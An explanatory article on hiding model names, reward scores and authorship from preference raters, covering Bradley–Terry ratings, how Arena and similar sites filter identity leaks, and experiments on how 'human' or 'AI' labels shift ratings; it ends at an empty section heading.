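# Blinding preference raters to model names, reward scores and the source of each response

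## What preference raters do and what can be hidden from them

Developers of AI chatbots compare and improve their systems by asking raters which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The rater may be a person or another language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers use these judgments, called preference ratings, to train new models, and several organisations publish rankings computed from them. Blinding means hiding from raters any information outside the response that could sway them, such as the name of the model that wrote it. Similarly, researchers often don't tell patients in a drug trial whether they took the drug or a placebo, because patients who know may report what they expected to feel.

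### Who rates, and what for

Raters compare responses because comparing is easier than writing or scoring them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Raters also use absolute scores differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 is another's 3, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise votes for that reason. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. A common scale has five points, with a tie in the middle, while an early Anthropic interface had eight, which ruled out ties. Trainers usually discard how much better the winner was and keep only which response won.

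Paid professionals produce most of the ratings behind the best-known models, and ordinary users supply others. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which one the user prefers, and this feedback probably goes into later training, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes. Raters often disagree. The same paper reports that the annotators OpenAI selected agreed with each other 76% of the time and Anthropic's agreed 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

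Language models are cheaper raters than people. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs that people had already rated, and the models agreed with the people roughly 70% of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy with little bias, while ratings from models have little noise and more bias. Collecting more votes averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias toward one model's name.

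Training mostly uses the ratings indirectly. Developers first train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single number, the reward score, for a prompt and a response. If two responses get scores r1 and r2, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the one scored r1 is 1 / (1 + e^(r2 − r1)). For scores of 2 and 1, this gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers the response scored 2. Developers adjust the reward model so that these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible, then train the chatbot to write responses that score high.

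A reward model of this kind takes in only the prompt and the text of the response. If raters see the names and favor a famous model because it is famous, the reward model will be fitted to reward whatever features of the text tend to come with that model, perhaps its phrasing or length. The next chatbot then learns to write like the famous one, whether or not raters liked the writing.

Public rankings use raters' votes directly. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that opened in April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote. *MedArena* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to medicine, with clinicians as the raters.

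### Names, scores and provenance

When raters can see a model's name, what they have read about the company, their past experience with the product, and any loyalty or dislike they feel influence their votes. These influences apply to all of the model's responses, good or bad.

A machine's score or verdict is a different sort of information because it concerns the particular response. It may come from a reward model, or from an assisting model that comments on the candidates to help the rater. It may well be right, so hiding it can deprive raters of useful information, but showing it makes their ratings less independent. Developers collect new ratings partly to correct the reward model they already have. If raters lean toward that model's scores, the new ratings will repeat its mistakes, and developers may take them for human judgments.

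Provenance is whether a response came from a person, a given model, or a person working with a model. It overlaps with the model's name, but a rater can know one without the other. For example, the label "written by AI" gives the provenance without the name. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes datasets in which annotators label responses from language models or from humans. Some rankings also include people. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which measures how much paid remote work AI systems can do, sets the human baseline at 1,000 points and places the models on the same scale. A rater who dislikes machine-made work and can see which entries are machine-made could lower every model's score on such a scale.

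The source of a response also matters when the model's reputation plays no part. A rater may be working with an assisting model that has drafted one of the two candidate responses. After reading the assistant's reasoning, the rater knows which draft agrees with it, so hiding model names doesn't help. The interface would have to hide which draft is the assistant's, and the assistant's comments could still reveal it.

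### Why hiding names does not replace shuffling the order

Where a response appears on the screen or in the prompt also influences raters, regardless of who wrote it. The usual remedy is to randomize the order.

Response order can have a very large effect on language models as raters. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts, with each pair shown in both orders. The model chose the first text between 10.9% and 92.3% of the time, depending on the run. The lowest figure came from GPT-3.5 judging film summaries. In the median run, the model's choice flipped on 40% of the items when the texts changed places. Other set-ups show a much smaller effect. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had language models rank five responses at a time, and the response in any given position came top between 17.9% and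 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The paper's evaluations still shuffled the order for every call, which takes almost no effort.

Position and authorship seem to affect raters' choices separately, at least in the four sets of runs where *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* could check. Order decided 42% of items when the rater judged its own model's text and 41% when it judged another model's.

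Hiding model names and shuffling the order of responses address different biases. If an interface hides the names but always puts the new model on the left, any bias toward the left response raises the new model's score, and raters who notice the pattern can identify its responses. If the interface shuffles the order but shows the names, a bias toward the left affects both models equally and cancels out over many votes, but the names can still influence raters wherever the responses appear.

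Shuffling the order of the responses makes a comparison fair, but it doesn't make the rater more attentive. Suppose order decides 40% of a rater's choices, and model A wins 70% of the rest. After shuffling, A gets half of the first group and 70% of the second, or 62% overall. A still wins, but by a smaller margin than if the rater had judged only the content. When the raters are language models, researchers can get around this by showing every pair in both orders and keeping only the items where the rater picks the same response both times.

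### What a name is worth in points

A ranking needs one number per model, and the standard way of getting from votes to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model a strength and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths. On the scale that leaderboards borrowed from chess, with R_A and R_B as the ratings of models A and B, the formula is

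P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted win rate of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's rate to 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives it odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The 400 in the formula is a convention. Statisticians usually write the formula with e in place of 10 and a strength θ in place of the rating R. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts θ to R by R = 1500 + (400/ln 10)θ, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. The 1500 cancels in every comparison, so only differences between ratings matter.

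A program finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the recorded votes most probable, usually counting a tie as half a win for each side. The older Elo method, from chess, instead updates both players' ratings after every game. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), for instance, when two equally rated models compete, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and switched to Bradley–Terry because its coefficients are better for statistical estimation.

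The formula has no place for a name. If raters see names and care about them, one more term supplies it. Let L_A be the number of points that A's name adds when raters can see it, and L_B the same for B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(((R_B + L_B) − (R_A + L_A))/400))

Blinding sets both L terms to zero, which reduces the formula to the first one. Without blinding, if two models are equally good (R_A = R_B) and A's name adds 50 points while B's adds none, the exponent is −50/400, or −0.125. Ten to that power is about 0.75, so A gets 1/1.75, or about 57%, of the votes without having written anything better. In the early Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4-0613 and Mistral Medium came out even over 566 blind battles. If one of their names had added 50 points, that model would have been expected to win about 323 of them.

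The same 50 points matter less when one model is much stronger than the other. If a model already leads by 400 points, they raise its expected win rate only from 91% to 93%. Showing names therefore distorts results most between models with similar ratings, as those at the top of a leaderboard usually are.

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) extended the model in this way for style, adding terms for features such as length, and a label term fits into the same equation. Length varies from one response to the next, so the votes contain the information needed to separate its effect from the model's strength. But if every vote on A shows A's name, R_A and L_A always appear added together, and a strong model with a little-known name can produce the same votes as a weaker one with a famous name. Separating the effect of the name from the model's strength requires some votes with the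 name hidden, or responses that carry the wrong name.

Arena has both kinds of votes, because it also lets users choose two named models to compare. According to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes are used for research and never for the rankings. Subtracting one set from the other would still not isolate L, because users who choose their models differ from users who are assigned them, and probably bring different prompts.

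### What a preference rating should measure

Blinding is based on the assumption that a rating should measure only the response, but designers still have to decide what the response includes. Lambert observes that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Speed is a property of the system that doesn't appear in the text. A designer who wants ratings of the text will hold back both responses until both are complete, while one who wants ratings of the whole experience will let raters see the difference in speed.

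The larger objection to blinding is that trust in a known source is a legitimate part of what users prefer. Few people can check a medical or legal answer on the spot, so the source's record is evidence about the answer. A result from Chiang and colleagues supports this objection. They gave battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B to graduate students, who also judged blind but spent three to five minutes on each checking the facts. The students preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 89% and 87% of cases, compared with 81% for the site's users. The paper attributes most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. A hurried user who knew which answer came from GPT-4-Turbo and trusted it would have voted more like the students.

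Trusting a model's reputation helps raters when the reputation is correct. If it is out of date, the same trust pushes votes the wrong way, and the votes alone wouldn't reveal the error. Public rankings have a further problem because they help create reputations. If names sway the votes, a top-ranked model gets extra votes because of its rank, and a newcomer with better responses starts at a disadvantage.

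The case for blinding is strong when votes build a ranking, and at least as strong when they train a reward model, which learns only from the text. If raters favor a response because of the company's record, a chatbot trained on their votes can't acquire that record by imitating the company's sentences. At most it learns to sound trustworthy, which is worse than learning nothing.

Other questions require raters to see the names. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will act on an assistant's advice learns little if the doctors don't know which assistant gave it. The same goes for a company that wants to know which of two products its customers will stay with, because the customers will see the brand every day. Lambert, drawing on development economics, separates choice (what do I want?) from preference (is X better than Y?). Blind votes measure preference, but people can prefer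 one product's answer and still choose the other product. A team that needs to measure both can collect blind and open votes on the same responses and report L as a separate number.

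## How anonymous arenas hide model names

Arena hides the models' names until a user votes. That isn't enough to keep the models anonymous, because users ask them who they are, and some users enter a battle straight from a chat with a model they chose by name.

### One battle, from the prompt to the reveal

A visitor starts a battle by typing a prompt of their own choice. Chiang and colleagues expected this freedom to keep visitors interested and to bring in prompts that resemble everyday use. Arena then draws two models without the visitor's input. This matters for blinding because a visitor who picked the models would know which two had written the answers.

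The draw is random, but some models come up more often than others. In its first year, Arena favored pairs of similar strength, since a vote is more informative when the outcome is hard to predict. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), usually gives public models equal chances but raises the chances of new and leading ones. When computing ratings, Arena gives less weight to pairings that came up often, so a model doesn't gain points just by appearing more.

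The answers appear side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. A visitor who can't decide can keep chatting with both models, but most don't. In the data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, where a turn is one prompt and the answers to it. The visitor then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad".

Arena shows the two models' names right after the vote. It then draws two new models for the next prompt, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, because otherwise the visitor would know the names when voting again. However, the new models may not receive the earlier conversation.

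Arena presents the reveal as a chance for visitors to discover which model they preferred. But each reveal also shows them a sample of writing with the name of the model that wrote it, so regular visitors may learn to recognize some models.

### Which votes count

Besides battles, Arena has a side-by-side mode for named models and a direct mode, where users chat with one chosen model and don't vote. Side-by-side votes don't count toward the ranking because the names could sway them. Users also choose the models in that mode, so a fan of one company could repeatedly pair its model with rivals and vote for it. In battles, that fan would have to wait for the model to come up and then recognize it.

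Arena applies the same rule when names appear partway through the voting. It first ran its video comparisons on the chat service Discord, where several people could vote on the same pair of videos and the model names appeared after the second vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the video leaderboards that opened in August 2025 counted only votes cast before the names appeared. Arena has since moved the video comparisons to its own website, where only the person who wrote the prompt can vote.

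A newer kind of battle is harder to classify. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May it began counting these votes. The user doesn't see the two names, but has just been talking to a model chosen by name, and the new answers continue that conversation. Arena found that a model had an advantage if it came from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier answers. This could be partly because users who picked a company's model probably like the way its models write. An answer may also fit the conversation better if its style is similar to that of the earlier answers.

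Arena corrects for the advantage by adding a term, S, to the Bradley–Terry model. S is the number of points that a shared organization is worth. It works like the name term L, but Arena can estimate S from the votes because the same model has the advantage in some battles and not in others. Arena also fits a term for a bias toward the left-hand answer, which it noticed in the same battles.

S is an average over all users and companies. If one company's users are especially attached to its style, the correction takes too little from that company's models and too much from everyone else's.

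### Codenames for unreleased models

Companies test models on Arena before releasing them, and Arena lists these models under codenames. The codename hides which company made the model when Arena reveals the names after a vote. It makes no difference to the vote itself, since visitors see no names until they have voted.

Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 counts a model as unreleased if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are not public and no public service or API (an interface for other programs) offers it. Arena gives each unreleased model its own label and keeps it in battles until the company withdraws it or its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Arena then sends the company the results privately and takes the model off the site. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two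 public models.

Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score. But a company can test several versions of an unreleased model and release only the one that scored best, and part of that score will be luck.

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each in 1,000 battles against one equally strong opponent. Each rating has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2/√1000 on the θ scale, or about 11 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 17 points too high on average.

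Arena's "preliminary" tag, introduced on 18 September 2025, gives some protection against this. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Luck in the earlier votes doesn't affect the new ones, so the score should move toward the model's true strength.

A company can also have a score published shortly before general release if it lets visitors use the model in Arena's direct chat. It must publicly promise general access within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the company breaks these terms, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test it again. The written confirmation is needed because outsiders can't easily check that the released model is the one that received the votes.

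Codenames also affect the data researchers receive. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the early Arena, planned to publish 20% of the votes with the models' real names, but to label any model that had never been on the leaderboard "anonymous". Researchers could then check most of the published battles for leaks or favoritism, but not tell which company's unreleased models had taken part.

### When a conversation gives the name away

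A model can name itself in its answer, so Arena discarded from its early data every conversation that contained the name of a model or company, such as GPT, Claude, OpenAI or Anthropic. A keyword search is easy to run, but it drops harmless conversations, such as a question about OpenAI's finances, and misses answers that describe the model's maker without naming it.

On 14 July 2025, Arena announced a stronger filter. A language model reads each conversation and labels it an identity leak if the user directly tries to find out which model is answering, for example by asking "What is your name?" Arena removes these conversations and others associated with them. It reported that the label applied to less than 4% of all votes.

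The classifier looks at the user's prompt, so Arena also loses votes from users who asked for a model's name but didn't learn it. Missing a leak is a more serious error. If a model mentions its name in reply to an innocent prompt, the classifier has nothing to detect, and only a check on the answers, such as the old keyword search, would catch the leak. Arena lets companies write a system prompt for their public models, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, and a company could use it to tell its model not to reveal its name.

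Leaks on this scale could distort the rankings if nobody removed them. If a model would otherwise win half of its battles, but in 4% of them the visitors learn its name and all vote for it, its win rate rises to 52%, which adds about 14 points to its rating. The real distortion is probably smaller, since not everyone who learns the names will favor the same model, but 14 points can be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

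The changelog entry of 14 July 2025 also includes a figure of about 10% for deduplication, which is separate from the filter for identity leaks. Deduplication limits how much a few very common prompts can influence the ranking. Arena counts how often each prompt appears, and for the most frequent 0.5% it keeps a limited number of conversations and discards the rest. The two percentages don't simply add up to 14%, because a common prompt such as "Who are you?" could fall under both filters.

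On 13 January 2026, Arena finished rebuilding its data pipeline and said that it now applied its filters, including leak detection, more consistently across all votes. The rankings barely moved, although Arena warned of larger shifts for models with few votes. The small change in rankings is only weak evidence that leaks had done little harm before, because the rebuild changed several things at once.

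In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe the arena of that name, which was built by the lab they work for. It compares agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating a computer. Two agents do the same task on separate virtual desktops, and a judge replays both runs and picks the better one. The server doesn't send the agents' names to the judge's screen until after the vote, so the judge can't find them hidden in the page.

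Before computing its ratings, CoArena first discards battles in which any text visible to the judge named a model. It then discards battles with technical faults, such as a missing run or unequal step limits, and battles that the user cut short on one side. Last, it removes votes by untrusted judges and votes cast faster than anyone could have read the results, and drops any battle left with no votes. CoArena publishes the number of exclusions beside the ratings.

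CoArena's test suits blinding better than Arena's classifier, because blinding fails when a rater sees a model's name, whether or not anyone asked for it. Publishing the count also lets readers see how often this happened. But Kovuru and Jannu report no measured counts, and the numbers in their paper are worked examples. A text check could also miss a name that appears only in a screenshot.

### Blind comparisons outside Arena

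Like Arena, many other comparisons show two unnamed answers, take a vote and then reveal the models' names. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which opened in October 2024 and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its data is in French. After the vote, the site shows the models' names and an estimate of the energy each answer used. Withholding the energy estimate until then is also a form of blinding, because users who saw it first might mark down the model that used more energy.

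The French government publishes the votes as open data for training and research. Before publication, a filter removes conversations that seem to contain personal information, about 5% of the total. Conversations in which a model names itself could pass this filter, so anyone who trains a reward model on the votes should search for model names first.

Other published datasets use the same basic design. Chou and colleagues use only votes from anonymous chats to rank models that read images. In SciArena, the research institute Ai2 hid model names from researchers until they had compared answers to scientific questions and voted. SciArena's 1,693 users cast 3,919 votes and wrote 985 explanations of their choices. Explanations like these could help detect failures of blinding, because a voter who thinks they know the model may mention it.

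A single comparison may involve several votes. *3DGen-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an arena for AI-generated 3D objects, where visitors judge each pair on five qualities, including shape, texture and fit to the prompt. The model names stay hidden until the visitor has voted on all five. If they appeared after the first vote, the other four would no longer be blind.

The site also has a direct chat and battles between named models, but the researchers report 8,045 anonymous votes from the public and an accompanying leaderboard. They gave unnamed pairs to 47 paid annotators as well. Visitors see the same three kinds of rotating video for every object instead of handling the 3D files, which also prevents them from guessing the model from its file format.

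SEAL Showdown, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), is only partly blind. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs a chat application in which users choose a model, talk to it normally, and are occasionally offered a comparison. Users can decline only before any answers appear, so they can't skip a comparison because of what they read. If they accept, one answer comes from the model they have been using and the other from a hidden opponent. After they vote, the application shows both names, continues the conversation with the winning answer, and suggests switching to the winning model.

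Showdown's users know that one of the two answers comes from the model they were just talking to, and they can compare both answers with its style in the earlier conversation. Scale AI adds a term to its Bradley–Terry model for being the model already in use, much as Arena does for a shared organization. This blinding is weaker, but it lets Scale AI collect votes on questions that users wanted answered anyway.

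Scale AI later had a reason to check whether this design distorted its results, because GPT-5 ranked much lower on Showdown than on other tests. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5 describes a follow-up test in which annotators wrote prompts specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 did poorly in this test too, losing most of its battles against 11 of the 12 opponents. The design of Showdown is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low ranking, although one model's results aren't enough to measure the advantage of the model already in use.

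Surge AI, a company that provides raters to AI developers, hid the model names when it compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed its older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users complained that GPT-4o had been friendlier. Raters who saw the names could easily have voted based on that dispute instead of the answers. Surge AI had 490 paid raters hold 850 conversations on personal topics, such as asking for advice or venting. The models appeared as "Model A" and "Model B", and Surge AI randomly assigned these labels for each conversation.

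The raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% ties. That is about 408 votes against 366, and if raters liked the two models equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The preference is therefore less clear than Surge AI concludes. The comparison does show that GPT-4o's fans weren't just attached to the name, since raters who couldn't see it liked GPT-4o at least about as much as GPT-5.

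### What the interface gives away

An interface can reveal something about a model even when neither the page nor the answers contain its name. The best-documented example is speed. SEAL Showdown displays both answers as the models produce them, so users can see which is slower. A long pause before an answer suggests a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying.

Scale AI measured the difference in loading time for each pair and found that users tended to prefer the answer that took longer. It suspects that they take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible. When Scale AI adjusted the ranking for loading time, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from a tie for second place to seventh. Slower answers don't always do better, though, because in Scale AI's follow-up on GPT-5, users ranked the model lower when it spent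 more effort on reasoning.

CoArena opens a battle for judging only after both agents have finished, so the judge doesn't wait longer for one than for the other. Doing the same with chatbots would make users wait for the slower model before they could start reading.

Formatting can also make a model stand out. Showdown displays Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, as formatted text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often sent answers without Markdown, so they appeared as plain text next to a formatted answer. When Scale AI adjusted for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. This kind of adjustment, called style control, corrects the ranking for users' preference for formatting, but it doesn't stop them from recognizing a model by its plain text.

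Refusals, citations and watermarks could also identify a model, although the evidence for this is much weaker. A model may refuse requests with the same stock phrase each time, a search model may number its sources in a distinctive way, and a company may watermark its images. In August 2025, Arena noticed that answer style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it stopped adjusting the search leaderboard for style while it studied the difference. None of these clues would trigger the July 2025 classifier, because the user hasn't asked about the model's identity. A keyword search would also miss them unless the answer's text included the model's name.

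## How human ratings change when the source is shown

Arenas hide model names, and how much this matters depends on how far votes would shift if raters saw them. Most experiments on this question tell people only whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A few vary which AI model people believe they are using, but they don't collect the kind of vote that an arena counts.

### The same texts under three sets of labels

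Suppose raters choose between a person's text and a model's text on the same subject without knowing which is which, and 55% choose the model's. A second group, picked at random, sees the same texts with their true sources, and only 45% choose the model's. Unless the drop is due to chance, the labels caused it. The raters may simply prefer things that people made, or the labels may have helped them read better, since someone who knows that a summary came from a model may check it for invented facts and find some.

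To test whether raters who see labels are responding to real qualities of the texts, researchers add a third group and swap its labels, so that the model's text is labeled "human" and the person's text is labeled "AI". If the votes still follow the labels, the raters are responding to the labels instead. Each rater has to stay in one group, because anyone who saw the same text under two labels would realize what the experiment was about.

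Swapping the labels also makes the label effect easy to calculate. Let M be the model's lead over the person, in leaderboard points, when raters see no labels. Let D be the number of points a response gains from being labeled "human" instead of "AI". The model's lead is M − D with true labels and M + D with swapped labels, so D is half the difference between these two leads.

Raters who compare a labeled pair see both labels, so a bonus for "human" and a penalty for "AI" change their votes in the same way. Votes on pairs can therefore show only the combined effect of the two labels. Separating the bonus from the penalty requires ratings of one text at a time.

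### Choosing between a person's text and a model's

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran all three groups on three tasks. For each task they took 200 texts written by people: introductions to Wikipedia articles, short summaries of news stories, and paragraphs arguing for a position on a disputed topic. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B rephrased the introductions, summarized the same stories and argued for the same positions at a similar length. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, compared the person's text with a model's. Each group cast 1,800 votes per task, for a total of 16,200.

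With the sources hidden, workers chose the models' rephrasings 51.2% of the time. Showing the true labels lowered this to 35.2%, and swapping the labels raised it to 68.4%. Preferences for summaries and arguments shifted by about as much or more, and the pattern was the same for each of the three models. The preference of over 30% for the human label reported in the abstract is a relative change. Under true labels, the share of votes for the person's rephrasing rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points.

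Workers in the blind group still had beliefs about the source, because Zhu and colleagues asked them before they voted to guess which text a person had written. Their guesses were no better than chance for rephrasings and arguments, but 56.9% were right for summaries.

Workers may have treated their own guesses as labels. If so, 56.9% of the blind votes on summaries should resemble the votes with true labels, where 39.2% chose the model, and the other 43.1% should resemble the votes with swapped labels, where 76.5% did. The models would then get 55.3% of the votes, and they actually got 55.0%. If the workers had ignored their guesses, the formula with M and D would predict about 59%. For the other two tasks, both calculations differ from the observed shares by no more than chance could explain, so only the summaries help distinguish the two explanations. Asking for a guess first probably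 encouraged workers to use it. Still, raters who can't see the source may guess it and vote based on that guess.

The effect might be smaller with more careful raters. Zhu and colleagues accepted workers with an approval rate above 80%, a lenient threshold, and discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds. A hurried worker can choose between two similar paragraphs by their labels without reading either.

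Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, found a smaller effect with a literary task. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin had GPT-4 retell the story in 30 of these styles and asked 556 people whether Queneau's version, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched the style. Each person judged five styles. The blind group saw no mention of AI, which makes it a cleaner baseline than a group that has to guess the source. It chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. People who saw true labels chose it 47.8% of the time, and people who saw swapped labels chose it 61.5% of the time.

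The table gives the share of votes for the AI's text in both experiments, and D in leaderboard points.

| Experiment and task | Source hidden | True labels | Swapped labels | D, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 120 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 141 |
| Zhu and colleagues, arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 116 |
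| Haverals and Martin, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 48 |

A label worth 120 points turns an even match into a win rate of 67%. The 48 points from the literary experiment are harder to interpret, because the labels named the author as well as marking the text as human or AI. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Some raters may have favored a celebrated author rather than human writing in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels, but only with language models as raters, so the two influences haven't been separated for human raters.

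When two models compete, both responses would carry the label "AI", so D cancels out. D matters when people and models compete in the same ranking, as in *Remote Labor Index*, or when a training set mixes their responses. Zhu and colleagues worry particularly about training, because a model trained on such ratings may learn to sound like a person.

The effect was much smaller in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025). The researchers had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama answer 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, on subjects from therapy to the origins of the Second World War. Each of the 846 participants compared a person's answer with a model's on up to five questions, and a random subset could see the sources. Seeing them raised the log-odds of choosing the person's answer by 0.109, which is equivalent to 19 points on the leaderboard scale and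 at most 2.7 percentage points. Both groups still chose the models' answers more often.

Even a small effect is doubtful. The researchers clustered their standard errors by gender, which treats everyone of the same gender as one group whose errors may be related. This method needs dozens of groups to work, and gender gives only two or three. The same weakness affects their finding that the labels changed men's ratings more than women's. The experiment also had no group with swapped labels, so it can't show whether raters reacted to the label itself or used it to notice something in the answers.

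Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, collected ratings of single texts, so they could look for the bonus and the penalty separately. Ten professional writers at a consulting firm wrote short advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and short appeals for causes such as recycling. ChatGPT wrote its own versions. In one mixed set, the writers revised or drew on ChatGPT's drafts, and in another, ChatGPT revised or drew on the writers' drafts. The texts were rated by 1,201 people on a seven-point scale of satisfaction, and these people also stated how much they would pay to use them, up to $1,000.

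People who weren't told the sources rated the texts written by ChatGPT alone highest. People who saw the source of each text rated those written only by professionals higher than the first group did, and were willing to pay more for them. Labeling the other three kinds of text made no detectable difference, even for texts that a professional had finished from an AI draft. Zhang and Gosline conclude that people favor human work but aren't averse to AI work.

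If that holds generally, telling raters that a response came from an AI lowers its rating only when it is compared with a purely human one. But the experiment had no swapped labels, and the professionals' texts came with a claim of expertise. A label such as "written by a person" might raise ratings less.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 readers with a background in machine learning three versions of research paper abstracts: the original, one that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and the original edited by the same model. The readers rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully generated ones lowest. Some readers saw how each abstract was written, while others had to guess. Those who guessed did so poorly but were confident in their guesses.

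Readers who believed a model had been involved also judged the abstracts differently on qualities such as clarity and credibility. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that swaps the labels, because the judgment may have caused the belief. A reader who finds an abstract vague may conclude that a machine wrote it.

### Where the label changes little

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels change what people believe after reading a text. They had GPT-4o write messages in favor of four little-known policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and gave one message to each of 1,601 Americans. A third of the participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, a third that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no author. Most people believed the label,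 including 89% of those who were falsely told that a person was the author.

Gallegos and colleagues found that the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.0 point less than people who saw the human label (95% confidence interval: 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). This difference was not significant, but the data are also consistent with the AI label reducing the messages' effect by almost a third. When the researchers left out participants who didn't believe the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of significance. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label.

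*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample, 3,861 British adults drawn at random from postal addresses. The participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in learning more about the policy, but supported it as much as the other readers did.

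### Why some experiments find large effects and others don't

The effect of showing the source probably depends most on what researchers ask about. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same label on the same article lowered its perceived accuracy but did not change support for the policy. In an earlier study that Akpinar and colleagues summarize, readers trusted the quality of a text equally with and without an AI label, but thought less of the writer who had used AI. Labels seem to affect judgments of a source and its work more readily than opinions on the subject of the text.

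The persuasion experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Gallegos and colleagues can be compared more closely because both used texts by GPT-4o on topics from the same collection of debatable claims. Zhu and colleagues asked which paragraph supported the argument better, and the vote for the AI's paragraph differed by 32 percentage points between true and swapped labels. The labels made a difference of only about one point in a hundred when Gallegos and colleagues measured how far a message had changed people's minds. Readers may call a text less convincing because an AI wrote it and still be convinced by it.

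Preference raters judge which response is better, and Zhu and colleagues asked a similar question. The finding that labels don't weaken persuasion therefore gives little reason to think that showing raters the sources leaves their ratings unchanged.

The format of the question also differs. A rater choosing between two similar texts, one labeled "human" and the other "AI", can easily use the labels to break a tie. A reader who sees a single text, labeled or not, has nothing to compare it with. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label assumed that a person had written the message, and 31% assumed an AI had. Comparing a label with no label therefore understates the difference between "AI" and "human", because some people who see no label already believe they are reading AI text.

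A label's wording can strengthen or weaken its effect. Gallegos and colleagues described both authors as experts, which may have removed the doubts about competence that a bare "AI Generated" label raises. Wang and colleagues showed their label only at the end of the article, after people had formed an impression. Their results also suggest that familiarity softens the effect, because participants who first read a short explanation of how newsrooms use generative AI marked the labeled article down less than those who hadn't. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many British adults had heard little about the technology, so the penalty may have shrunk since.

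None of this explains why the Quora experiment found so little effect, since it also asked people to choose between two texts with the sources shown. Perhaps its texts were less evenly matched, since the models' answers were longer on average than the human ones and raters preferred them anyway. Or its participants, recruited through the research site Prolific, may have read more carefully than workers on Mechanical Turk. Giving the same pairs to both kinds of worker could test the second explanation.

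### Naming one model rather than another

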